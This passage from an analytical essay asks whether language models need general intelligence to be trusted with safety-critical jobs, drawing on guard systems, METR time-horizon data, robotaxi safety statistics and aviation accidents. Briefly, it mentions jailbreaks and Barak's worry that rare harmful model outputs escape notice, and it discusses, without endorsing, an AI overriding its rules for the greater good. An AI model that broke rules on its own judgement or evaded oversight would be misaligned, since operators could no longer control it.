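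In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes separates reliability from robustness. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track, but only 10% of the time or not at all at high speed in cold rain. It is reliable on the track but not robust to distribution shift. Byrnes is willing to believe that developers can make language models equally reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. He doubts their robustness, noting that after years of work nobody has built one that users can't jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules). More testing under familiar conditions won't establish how a model behaves under unfamiliar ones. For that, Byrnes thinks, engineers need the kind of understanding that the Parker team had.

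No pilot would meet this standard either, but airlines employ pilots because they have a long record of how people behave in both good and bad weather. Engineers ask for the standard when they have no such record, so it can't be a general condition for trusting an operator.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that could found and run a company. Nobody could write a specification for that, because the company's best ideas don't exist yet. Many safety-critical jobs are narrower. A commenter suggested an approach associated with Nancy Leveson, one of Dulac's co-authors. Engineers using it specify the outcomes they must prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes possible, rather than everything the system should do. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, they design the system so that the device is never outdoors in a thunderstorm.

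### How a guard limits harm

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe two perspectives on when to rely on a system. The dependability perspective, which comes from fields such as aircraft flight control, requires near-complete understanding of how the system works, its hazards and how the design deals with them. The trustworthiness perspective accepts that developers can earn some confidence in an AI component itself by training, testing, analysing and restricting it. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two and favour the dependability end. In a 2025 report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they call for thorough understanding of a system's critical components. This would allow a system to include an AI component nobody understands, provided that safety depends on something else.

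That other system is a guard, and automatic emergency braking is a simple example. Engineers first choose a narrow set of conditions for it to cover, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. They give the guard its own simple sensor, usually radar, and a calculation based on the physics of braking. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) that can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second needs 30² / (2 × 7.5) = 60 metres to stop, ignoring any delay. The guard does nothing while a stationary obstacle is more than 60 metres away, and at 60 metres it brakes regardless of the AI driver's commands.

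This addresses the first premise of the general-intelligence argument. The guard responds to an obstacle in the road regardless of why the AI failed to avoid it, so the engineers don't need a list of the AI's failure modes. They still have to list the outcomes to prevent, but that list is usually much shorter.

A guard also makes safety easier to demonstrate. Suppose the AI driver creates a dangerous situation once every 10,000 hours, and the guard fails in one of every 1,000 such situations. If the two failures are independent, there is one accident every 10 million hours. Demonstrating that accident rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without an accident. Demonstrating the AI driver's rate of dangerous situations takes only about 30,000 hours without one, and engineers can test the guard separately.

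The guard is much less effective if it fails for the same reasons as the AI. If one in every 100 dangerous situations has a cause that also disables the guard, such as mud over both sensors, accidents happen about every 900,000 hours, eleven times as often as if the failures were independent. The worst case is a guard that checks each planned move against the AI's own picture of the road. If the AI has failed to detect a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving into them.

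Guards such as emergency braking have other limits. Emergency braking does nothing about hazards outside the conditions chosen for it. It can also activate for no good reason, or stop the car so hard that the one behind hits it. It wouldn't have helped the Cruise robotaxi that stopped in the middle of an intersection, because braking was the mistake. Someone also has to choose which outcomes a guard should prevent, and that choice is part of validation.

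They suggest adding a layer between the AI driver and the crude emergency guard. Suppose the driver classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard alone would detect an obstruction at the last moment and slam on the brakes. A second AI system, built differently from the first, could detect an unidentified object earlier and change lanes just in case. Nobody can prove that this second system is safe, but nobody has to, because its job is only to make emergencies less frequent, and the simple guard can still stop the car if it fails.

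Bloomfield and Rushby give two reasons why language models are harder to guard than self-driving cars. Developers of a general-purpose model don't know where people will use it, so they can't list the hazards. And an AI driver has an explicit map of nearby objects that engineers can inspect, whereas a language model has at most an implicit one. Their conclusion that language models are "completely unpredictable" is too strong, because a completely unpredictable system could not have kept Alhazmi's simulated plant within its safety limits in every run.

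The first difficulty shrinks when the model has a specific job. If a hospital used one to prepare prescriptions, a simple program could block any dose above the maximum for that drug. It would catch a tenfold overdose, whatever led the model to suggest it, but not a normal dose of the wrong drug. It also wouldn't have saved the patient in Nottingham, who received a drug by the wrong route, but a syringe that didn't fit a spinal needle would have. If a model writes code, an external checker may be able to test the code against a specification.

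In a 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attention has shifted from the safe use of AI to safe AI, when they think it should move the other way. Their complaint is fair where a guard can apply a simple test for a bad outcome. But some tasks, such as deciding whether a strange reading matters, have no such test, so safe use depends on the person or model making the decision.

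### When the procedures run out

Defenders of the general-intelligence view can reply that people designed all these layers, and that the layers still depend on people when something unforeseen happens. Reason agrees with much of this, and in *Human error* he calls human variability one of a system's most important safeguards, because people constantly adjust to events that no procedure covers. He reports that aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control centres follow the ordinary hierarchy most of the time, but pass control to the experts on the spot in an emergency.

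Reason's chapter on mindfulness describes two heart operations on newborn babies. In one, the surgeon left a swab inside the chest, where it pressed on a coronary artery. The scrub nurse's count showed that a swab was missing and she kept saying so, but the surgeon carried on. After ten minutes she said she would pass him no more instruments, which forced him to look for the swab, and he found it.

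A machine could do some of this. An instrument tray that locked whenever the count was wrong would have stopped the surgeon ten minutes sooner. It would also lock when a patient was bleeding and the surgeon needed a clamp more urgently than he needed to find the missing swab. The designer could add an exception for bleeding, and presumably another for the next emergency, but at some point the hospital needs somebody who can tell whether stopping is safe.

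In the other case, a scan showed that the baby had an arrangement of arteries found in about 1% of those who need the operation. The surgeon had never repaired one successfully, so he asked a colleague with a good record in such cases to operate instead, and the operation succeeded. The surgeon judged his own limits accurately and abstained, much as the second premise describes. He did so despite a professional culture that expected a good consultant to cope with anything, so the institution didn't help his judgement here. But two well-chosen stories can't show how often surgeons do this.

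Reason also thinks that staff can learn some of this judgement. He suggests that before starting a task they rate their own condition, the circumstances and how error-prone the task is, each from one to three. They should treat a total of six or more as a warning. The supervisor in Nottingham, new to his post and without senior staff nearby, would probably have scored eight or nine. Britain's National Patient Safety Agency built a training programme for nurses around the idea. The nurses mostly liked it, but that doesn't show that it prevented any harm. If it does work, part of what looks like general intelligence is a checklist that a model could also fill in, provided it could rate its own condition accurately.

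Improvisation can also do harm, because resourceful staff can keep an organisation running while its defences get worse. Reason cites Tucker and Edmondson's study of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, who met problems such as broken equipment and missing supplies. On 93% of the observed occasions, the nurses found a quick fix and carried on. Patients got their care, but the managers who could have removed the cause often didn't hear about the problem.

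The two views therefore mostly describe different parts of the same work. Procedures and equipment reduce how often anyone has to improvise, and people handle the situations that still require it and fix the procedures afterwards. The history of surgery is good evidence that the surrounding systems matter a great deal, but it can't show that the operator doesn't matter, because every surgeon was human.

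The views do conflict over what must pass the threshold in the fifth premise. On the general-intelligence view it is the operator, while on the systems view a regulator should license the whole arrangement, which might be safe with a mediocre model and dangerous with an excellent one. Licensing the whole arrangement is reasonable for a job whose bad outcomes engineers can list and block. It is less convincing for a reactor control room, where part of the operator's job is to deal with whatever engineers failed to list.

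Adapting a job to a new kind of worker also takes time. Hospitals could learn from decades of surgical accidents because the people making the mistakes didn't change much. Developers replace language models within months, and a check designed around one model's typical errors may be useless for the next. Simple guards mostly avoid this problem, since a car's braking distance doesn't depend on which model is driving it.

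## The case that models need enough skill, not a different kind of mind

When an airline hires a pilot, it checks a licence, a medical certificate and a logbook, but doesn't need a theory of how the pilot's mind works. On the skill view, a hospital or a power company should treat a language model the same way. It should find out how often the model fails at a particular job and compare that with how much failure the job can tolerate. General intelligence may be one way to lower the failure rate, but a model that achieved the same rate without it would be just as acceptable.

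### Reliable enough to be tempting

In 2025 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, compared models to employees with a skill profile that developers can measure and a small chance of doing something completely crazy. Such employees are useful under supervision, but nobody should fully trust them with sensitive infrastructure. Barak thinks how a model is used matters more than the field it is used in. A model that controls a surgical robot is safety-critical, but one that drafts hospital paperwork, or answers a doctor's questions and leaves the decision to the doctor, is not.

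Barak doesn't think people must understand a model's workings before they rely on it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, he notes that people already depend on corporations and software that nobody completely understands, and control them through specifications, regulations and contracts. For high-stakes work, he wants compliance to any required number of "nines", where 99.9% is three nines. He admits that nobody knows how to achieve this yet. Commercial aviation has about seven nines, with one fatal accident in roughly 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold.

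In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), on the same blog, Barak writes that partial success worries him more than total failure. He fears an alignment "uncanny valley" in which models follow people's intentions well enough for companies to deploy them, but no one notices the rare harmful exceptions until it is too late.

Suppose a hospital lets a model enter 1,000 drug orders a day with nobody checking them. If one order in 100 is dangerous, staff will see about ten on the first day and switch the model off. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the hospital has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day trial without one. The trial looks like a success and other hospitals copy it. Once 1,000 hospitals use the model this way, there are again about ten dangerous orders a day, now spread across all of them.

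To get out of the valley, developers would need a way to reduce the failure rate at will. Cryptographers can do this by lengthening a key, which exponentially reduces an attacker's chance of success. Barak says nobody knows how a model's reliability will depend on the computing power developers devote to it.

### From half the time to nearly always

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much work models can do. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on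 new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months.

No hospital would want a surgeon who succeeded half the time, so the horizon at stricter success rates matters more here. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of work, perhaps because a long task is a chain of steps and a failure at any one of them ruins the whole. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then complete half of all 27-hour tasks, a quarter of 54-hour tasks, and so on. Its success rate on a task of t hours is 2^(−t/27), so the longest task it can do with success rate q is

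t = 27 × log₂(1/q) hours.

The middle column below gives the results. The right-hand column comes from a later correction to the model.

| Required success rate | Longest task if the failure rate is constant | Longest task if it falls during the task (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

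These numbers are illustrative, and METR's data fit a constant failure rate only roughly. A constant rate implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it was only a quarter to a sixth as long, and they had too little data to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. The table's rows below 80% are therefore extrapolations.

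In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, t = 27 × [log₂(1/q)]^(1/k), which matches the old formula when k is 1. A k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Hamilton got values of around 0.6 for AI models. With the 50% point fixed, a falling rate means that more failures come early, so short tasks are less safe than a constant rate would imply. But METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

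The human results are a good reason not to use this formula to license anyone. Hamilton's k for people was about 0.37. With that k, a person with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about one second, which would disqualify every pilot and surgeon. The k may be this low partly because the human data mix people of different abilities.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences between tasks can distort the models' curves in the same way. If half of all tasks carry a constant 5% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50%, a model completes 72.5% of the one-hour tasks and 57.6% of the two-hour tasks. More than a quarter of attempts fail in the first hour, but only about a fifth of the remaining attempts fail in the second. The risk seems to fall because half the attempts at hard tasks failed in the first hour, leaving mostly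 easy tasks.

Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. In the older of METR's two public data sets, both runs succeeded more often than that for the five leading models. Under Zhao's assumptions, which the data can't verify, either models become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or tasks get harder for models faster than human working time increases. In the newer data set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

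Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly depends on length for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the range where the half-life puts the 99% horizon. Cutting a half-hour job into five-minute pieces may therefore leave each piece almost as likely to fail as the whole.

The 27-hour figure also depends on the human completion times used to calculate it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly change the doubling time. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

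Moving from benchmarks to ordinary work makes a bigger difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores, and reports that the estimates were 33 and 41 times too long. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful. These results don't refute the skill view, which doesn't claim that skill at one job carries over to another. They do mean that a company deciding whether a model should run a reactor has to test it on that job and can't rely on a software benchmark.

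### What it takes to demonstrate a threshold

Suppose a regulator will accept a model that fails at some task less than once in 10,000 attempts. The rule of three is a shortcut for the calculation that gave 300 million miles for a self-driving car: after n trials without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The model therefore needs to complete 30,000 trials without a failure.

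Good models can easily fail this test. A model that fails once in 20,000 attempts is twice as good as the regulator requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, it would have to fail at most about once in 585,000 attempts. The regulator could decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test would then need about 47,000 trials.

The trials also have to differ from one another. Nguyen and Fithian noticed that when METR ran a model several times on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. A developer who ran 300 tasks 100 times each would have 30,000 runs, but if the result for each task rarely varied, they would provide little more evidence than 300 trials. Even if every run succeeded, the developer could support a claimed failure rate of 1%, not the 0.01% that 30,000 independent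 successes would support.

The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. If engineers simulate 30,000 plant faults and the model handles them all, they have learned a lot, but only about the kinds of fault they thought to simulate. Checking the results also takes time, and if a specialist needs ten minutes to judge each trial, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model. A larger team could finish sooner, and a computer could do the checking where answers are clearly right or wrong.

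Nobody asks anything like this of people. Suppose a driving test covers ten miles and, as alyssavance guessed, each mile involves 100 decisions. A perfect drive is then 1,000 decisions without a fatal error, which can show only that the candidate makes fatal errors in fewer than three decisions per 1,000. The estimate for real drivers was one in 10 billion, about 30 million times lower. The examiner takes the rest on trust, with age as a proxy for what Koopman called maturity. Reactor operators face more scrutiny, but their exams also cover only a tiny part of what could happen at a plant.

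A defender of general intelligence will say it is reasonable to trust someone who passes a driving test because that person has a human mind. On the skill view, it is reasonable because millions of earlier candidates passed similar tests and most of them drove acceptably afterwards. Both may be right, but regulators can use this record without settling why people drive well. A new model has no such record, since its predecessors may have failed in quite different ways. Its advantage over people is that its copies are identical, so what one copy does is evidence about all the others, and a fleet can gather more experience in a year than any person could in a lifetime.

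### What robotaxis have shown

Robotaxis are the best available test of this. They drive with nobody at the wheel, and their mistakes can kill people, but they are not chatbots and few people would credit them with general intelligence. The largest US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

*Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports company figures covering 271 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026. By Waymo's count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and 93% fewer crashes with pedestrians. The 82% reduction represents 841 crashes avoided, so the cars must have had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

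These are the company's own numbers, but an independent comparison had a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, looked at about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Justin Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. Austin also seems to be an exception, judging by Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), and an average over several cities can hide poor results in one of them.

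The evidence is weaker for deaths alone. At the average US rate, human drivers would have had two or three deaths in 271 million miles, and even zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of the threshold set by the rule of three. But serious crashes are much more common than fatal ones, and a 95% reduction over that many miles is hard to explain as luck. A machine doesn't need a mind like a person's to drive more safely than people do in these five cities.

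One way to make this easier is to restrict where the system operates. Waymo chooses the cities and roads its cars serve and can suspend the service in bad weather, so the cars meet fewer surprises and their past miles resemble the ones passengers will ride. But that record is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a city they don't yet serve.

The second is remote human help. When a car meets something it can't interpret, it can stop instead of guessing and ask a member of staff, who answers or suggests a path while the car's own software keeps control. The safety record therefore belongs to the cars and the staff together, and someone who thinks general intelligence is necessary can fairly point out that the staff still supply it.

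On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic, as Junko Yoshida describes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked staff to confirm, and that the outage had created a backlog of these requests.

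This can happen quickly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each needs a minute of help every two hours. Eight or nine staff are then busy at any moment. If a blackout cuts power to the traffic lights and every car needs a minute of help every three minutes, the company needs 333 staff. It can't sensibly keep that many people on standby.

Koopman told Yoshida that the cars had suffered a common-cause failure. Cars running the same software all react to a dead traffic light in the same way, while human drivers vary. If 98% of a 1,000-car fleet copes, 20 cars are still stuck, possibly in front of ambulances. Shared software also affects when a car should stop. Stopping when in doubt is only a nuisance if one taxi does it, but it does much more harm when hundreds do it at once, and no single car's test record would reveal that.

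Koopman proposed a full dress rehearsal in San Francisco before the next big earthquake. The Federal Aviation Administration already requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years. A drill like this can expose a wrong assumption, such as an out-of-date phone number for the emergency room, that 30,000 ordinary trials would never test. It can't establish a failure rate, because it is only one trial.

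### Harder work for better workers

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) objects that models' skill may never be enough for the tasks they are given, because people give more capable systems harder tasks, so the systems keep operating near their limits and keep failing. METR's tests follow this pattern, as METR had to add longer tasks once models could do most of the old ones.

Under the half-life formula, a model with a one-hour horizon fails about one in 87 one-minute tasks. If its successor has a 27-hour horizon and its owners give it 27-minute tasks, it fails just as often, because the longer tasks cancel out the gain in reliability. On one-minute tasks, it would fail only about one in 2,300. Barak adds that the hardest work is often new by definition. If a company uses AI to direct a training run larger than any before it, neither the AI nor anybody else has a record of directing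 one that size.

This objection is strong where employers can keep enlarging the job, but weaker where a regulator fixes its scope. Landing an aircraft, for example, doesn't get harder as the pilot improves. Suppose a job consists of one-hour tasks and demands 99.99% success. At a constant failure rate, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 6,900 hours, which is eight doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about two and a half years, or about five with k at 0.6. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that the job resembles METR's tasks, so they are too uncertain to plan around. But they suggest that a fixed threshold, even a strict one, could be a few years away.

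But few critical jobs are completely fixed. A reactor operator has to deal with whatever goes wrong, even if no rule covers it. Barak's own standard is also broad. He wants models to follow the spirit of their instructions, as ordinary people on a jury would understand it, in situations the instructions don't cover. Developers can test that skill, but it sounds much like the general intelligence that, on the skill view, models wouldn't need.

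Barak does not want models to break rules for the greater good. He accepts that this excludes an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. Barak says people like Petrov have been essential to protecting humanity, and he wants humans to stay involved in high-stakes decisions, with real authority over them.

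## Whether people can tell when they are about to make a serious error

Petrov is famous partly because he was right. To find out whether operators can usually tell when they are about to make a serious error, researchers also have to study ordinary working days and people who noticed nothing wrong until it was too late.

### What crews do on ordinary flights

Investigators examine accidents in great detail, but hardly anyone records what a crew did on a flight that landed safely. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this to a mistake that Abraham Wald prevented in the Second World War. Allied planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald realised that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back, so the armour belonged where the survivors had no holes.

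Holbrook and colleagues cite a working group's figure that on 20% of flights something on the aircraft malfunctions and the crew has to step in. Most of the time the crew recovers without difficulty. Someone who studies only accidents misses these recoveries, sees that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, and may conclude that aircraft would be safer without pilots.

A NASA team later turned such figures into a striking ratio. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for a pilots' union magazine, they calculated that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every human error that contributes to an accident. The article gives two inputs, the 20% and a worldwide record of about 629,000 successful flights per accident from 2007 to 2016. Adding the 80% from the earlier report reproduces the result:

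629,000 × 0.20 = 125,800 flights with an intervention for every accident

125,800 / 0.80 = 157,250 for every accident involving human error

This ratio counts interventions, not accidents averted, and nobody knows what fraction of interventions prevent an accident. If it is one in 1,000, pilots prevent about 157 accidents for each one they contribute to. If it is only one in a million, they contribute to about six for each one they prevent. The second premise is also about people sensing their own errors, whereas in these cases a machine had malfunctioned, often setting off an alarm.

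The NASA team's interviews come closer to the second premise. The team asked 21 airline pilots, on breaks between flights at a US airport, to describe an unexpected event they had experienced. Pilots described monitoring their own workload and limits, working out when they would need to make extra time, and waiting when acting without a critical piece of information could make things worse. These behaviours closely match what the premise says people do. But the interviewers didn't ask how often pilots did these things, and pilots couldn't report warning signs they had never noticed.

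Flight data can't easily fill the gap. Holbrook and colleagues mention an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at US airports, in which only 12.4% of flights kept fully to the published heights and route. Some of the crews that deviated were presumably avoiding storms and others may have been careless, but their tracks look the same.

According to KUNC's *Air safety on autopilot problems spur investigation* (2011), safety auditors in the cockpit saw manual flying errors on one in four normal flights. Pilots corrected most of the mistakes they made with the automation, but in some of the accidents investigators studied, the crew didn't know the automation was off. Errors and recoveries are both routine, but the overall safety record doesn't show how many recoveries began with a pilot's own sense that something was wrong.

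### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when the crew heard two bangs. A turbine disc in one of the left engines had burst, and pieces of it had torn through the wing and damaged about 650 wires. *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013) describes what followed.

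The captain, Richard de Crespigny, first levelled the aircraft off. He expected the automatic throttle to reduce thrust, saw that it had stopped working, and reduced thrust by hand. Meanwhile the monitoring system, which displays each fault with a checklist for dealing with it, reported an overheating engine and then many other failures. De Crespigny put the total at more than 120 checklists, according to Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016).

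The crew considered landing immediately, but the aircraft was controllable and had ample fuel, so they decided to circle near the airport while they worked out what had happened. They asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes, but the checklists alone took about 50, and they kept reconsidering whether to wait any longer. Waiting added little risk while the aircraft flew well, whereas a hasty landing in an aircraft they didn't understand could have killed everyone.

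Working through the checklists was not enough, because the damage had affected the sensors they relied on. In *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015), on his website QF32.aero, de Crespigny suggests that the aircraft's systems needed to be better at telling a broken circuit from a genuine reading of zero. One warning also made no sense to the crew, because it concerned a hydraulic system that the right-hand engines powered, and all the damage seemed to be on the left. They wondered whether the monitoring system itself had failed, so they checked the engine and hydraulic displays and concluded that the monitoring system was probably working. They then followed the checklist for that warning.

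The crew were less trusting about fuel. The second officer had gone into the cabin and seen a trail of fuel half a metre wide coming from the left wing. They decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they could not be sure the fuel system was intact.

At some point de Crespigny stopped trying to keep track of everything that had broken. *Learning from Success* quotes him recalling that he was tired of reacting to alerts and wanted "something positive to focus on". He remembered Gene Kranz, the NASA flight director who told his team during Apollo 13 to work out what still worked on the spacecraft, and he did the same with the A380. He told Flight Safety Australia that the idea is to "build yourself basically a Cessna out of the parts that are left".

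The crew then tested their new understanding of the aircraft. Their landing software gave no result when they entered the maximum permitted landing weight, which was 41 tonnes below the aircraft's actual weight. When they entered the actual weight, it predicted that they would stop with 100 metres of runway to spare. The heavier weight gave a shorter landing distance because the software added a safety margin for each of nine failed systems at the lower weight but only one margin at the higher. The crew also tried out the controls before leaving the holding pattern and again whenever they changed the aircraft's configuration for landing. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody on board was hurt.

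People disagree about how much of this was independent judgement. Airbus told the investigators that every warning matched a real fault, and the ATSB found that the crew had followed standard procedures. In a reply to a reader's comment in *QF32 Book*, de Crespigny (2012) maintained that many of the checklists were incorrect and that the crew looked for a second indication before acting on any of them. The accounts are partly compatible, because a low-fuel warning can be valid even when the tank has a hole in it and pumping in more fuel would be a bad idea.

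The crew also had advantages. Five pilots were in the cockpit because two senior captains were there for a training check, and together the five had more than 72,000 flying hours. The investigators thought the captain and first officer would probably have managed without the others. Simulator tests showed that the damaged aircraft still had enough redundancy to fly safely, so its designers deserve some of the credit.

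Kranz's advice is the best evidence here for the third premise. De Crespigny applied an idea from a crippled spacecraft to an airliner, which is the kind of thing people mean by general intelligence. But he could list what still worked only because he knew the A380 extremely well. As a young man he rebuilt motorbike and car engines, and he told the Flight Safety Foundation that he has to learn a machine "from the ground up", not from its buttons and checklists.

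### Air France 447

Air France 447, which Cummings contrasted with the Hudson River landing, suffered a much smaller failure in June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots were at the controls. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, gives the timing almost second by second.

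Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying announced that they had lost the airspeed readings. He was right, but neither pilot called for the procedure for that situation. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and slowed down. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a continuous stall warning began, meaning that the wings were close to losing lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the copilot who was flying kept raising it. The warning continued for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA concluded that the crew "never understood that they were stalling".

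These pilots knew they were in trouble and asked for help, as the second premise says people do. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb, told his colleague several times to descend, and repeatedly called the captain back. But they didn't see that their own inputs were causing the problem. The captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and didn't identify the stall either.

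The aircraft's design made the situation harder to understand. Below 60 knots, its computers treated the readings that trigger the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot briefly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Pushing the nose down was the correct action, but to a confused person it would have seemed to set off the alarm.

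AIN's *The Problem with Automation* (2021) cites a study by the airline industry's trade association that offers a more general explanation: people reasoning consciously are easily overloaded under stress, misled by contradictory information, and bad at recognising their own errors. A sense of danger is much more useful to someone who can safely stop and think. The Qantas crew had an autopilot that kept working and nearly an hour to think, while the Air France crew had less than a minute before the stall warning became continuous.

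### Tired people and confident doctors

Accident reports can't show how common such failures of self-assessment are, because investigators don't choose flights at random. Experiments give a better idea, although they test simpler tasks.

For *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues studied 48 healthy adults in a sleep laboratory. For two weeks, one group could spend eight hours a night in bed, a second six hours and a third four. A fourth group went without sleep for three days. The participants repeatedly took tests of alertness, memory and mental arithmetic, and rated how sleepy they felt.

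The groups restricted to six or four hours of sleep got steadily worse at the tests. By the end, they performed as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then barely changed. The four-hour group performed worse than the six-hour group, but their ratings did not differ significantly. People seem to have noticed that they had become tired but not that their performance was still getting worse.

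A sleepiness rating isn't a prediction about a particular task, so people in the four-hour group might still have noticed individual slips. But an operator who decides whether to start a shift by judging whether they feel worse than yesterday will be misled. Limits on pilots' working hours help because they don't depend on how pilots feel, and they belong with the layered defences that Reason described.

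Doctors' ratings of their own competence are not much better. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (David Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies containing 20 comparisons between doctors' self-assessments and an external measure, such as a test or an observer's rating. Seven showed a positive relationship. The other 13 showed little relationship, none, or an inverse one, in which doctors who rated themselves higher did worse.

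In several of the studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident doctors assessed themselves least accurately. This is partly because someone at the bottom of a scale can only overrate themselves. Still, the review is a problem for the third premise. Medical schools select strongly for academic ability, so if general intelligence were enough for people to judge their own limits accurately, doctors should have been among the best at it.

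Poor self-assessment is less of a problem for the second premise, because a surgeon can notice that an operation is going badly without having an accurate opinion of their overall ability. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr (2011) tested this distinction in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*. Participants were poor at rating their own ability in a subject, but their confidence, hesitation and decisions to put off individual questions were all strongly related to whether they answered those questions correctly. The experts in SciPredict, a test of forecasting scientific results, likewise did far better on the experiments they considered predictable.

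People may be badly calibrated about themselves and still be good at telling easy cases from hard ones. Doctors' overall competence is only loosely related to their overall self-knowledge, so the weak link that Liu and colleagues found in models may not set models apart from people. If people do have an advantage, it is more likely to be in judging the case at hand.

### When a hunch deserves trust

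Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers on opposite sides of this question. Kahneman studied confident experts who made poor predictions, while Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly but couldn't say how. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough that the same signs usually come before the same outcomes, and when the person has had a long time to learn those signs with prompt, clear feedback. Feeling certain doesn't make up for the lack of either condition. They describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients who were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands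 between patients, so he was giving them the disease. His hunches kept coming true, and presumably he grew more confident in them.

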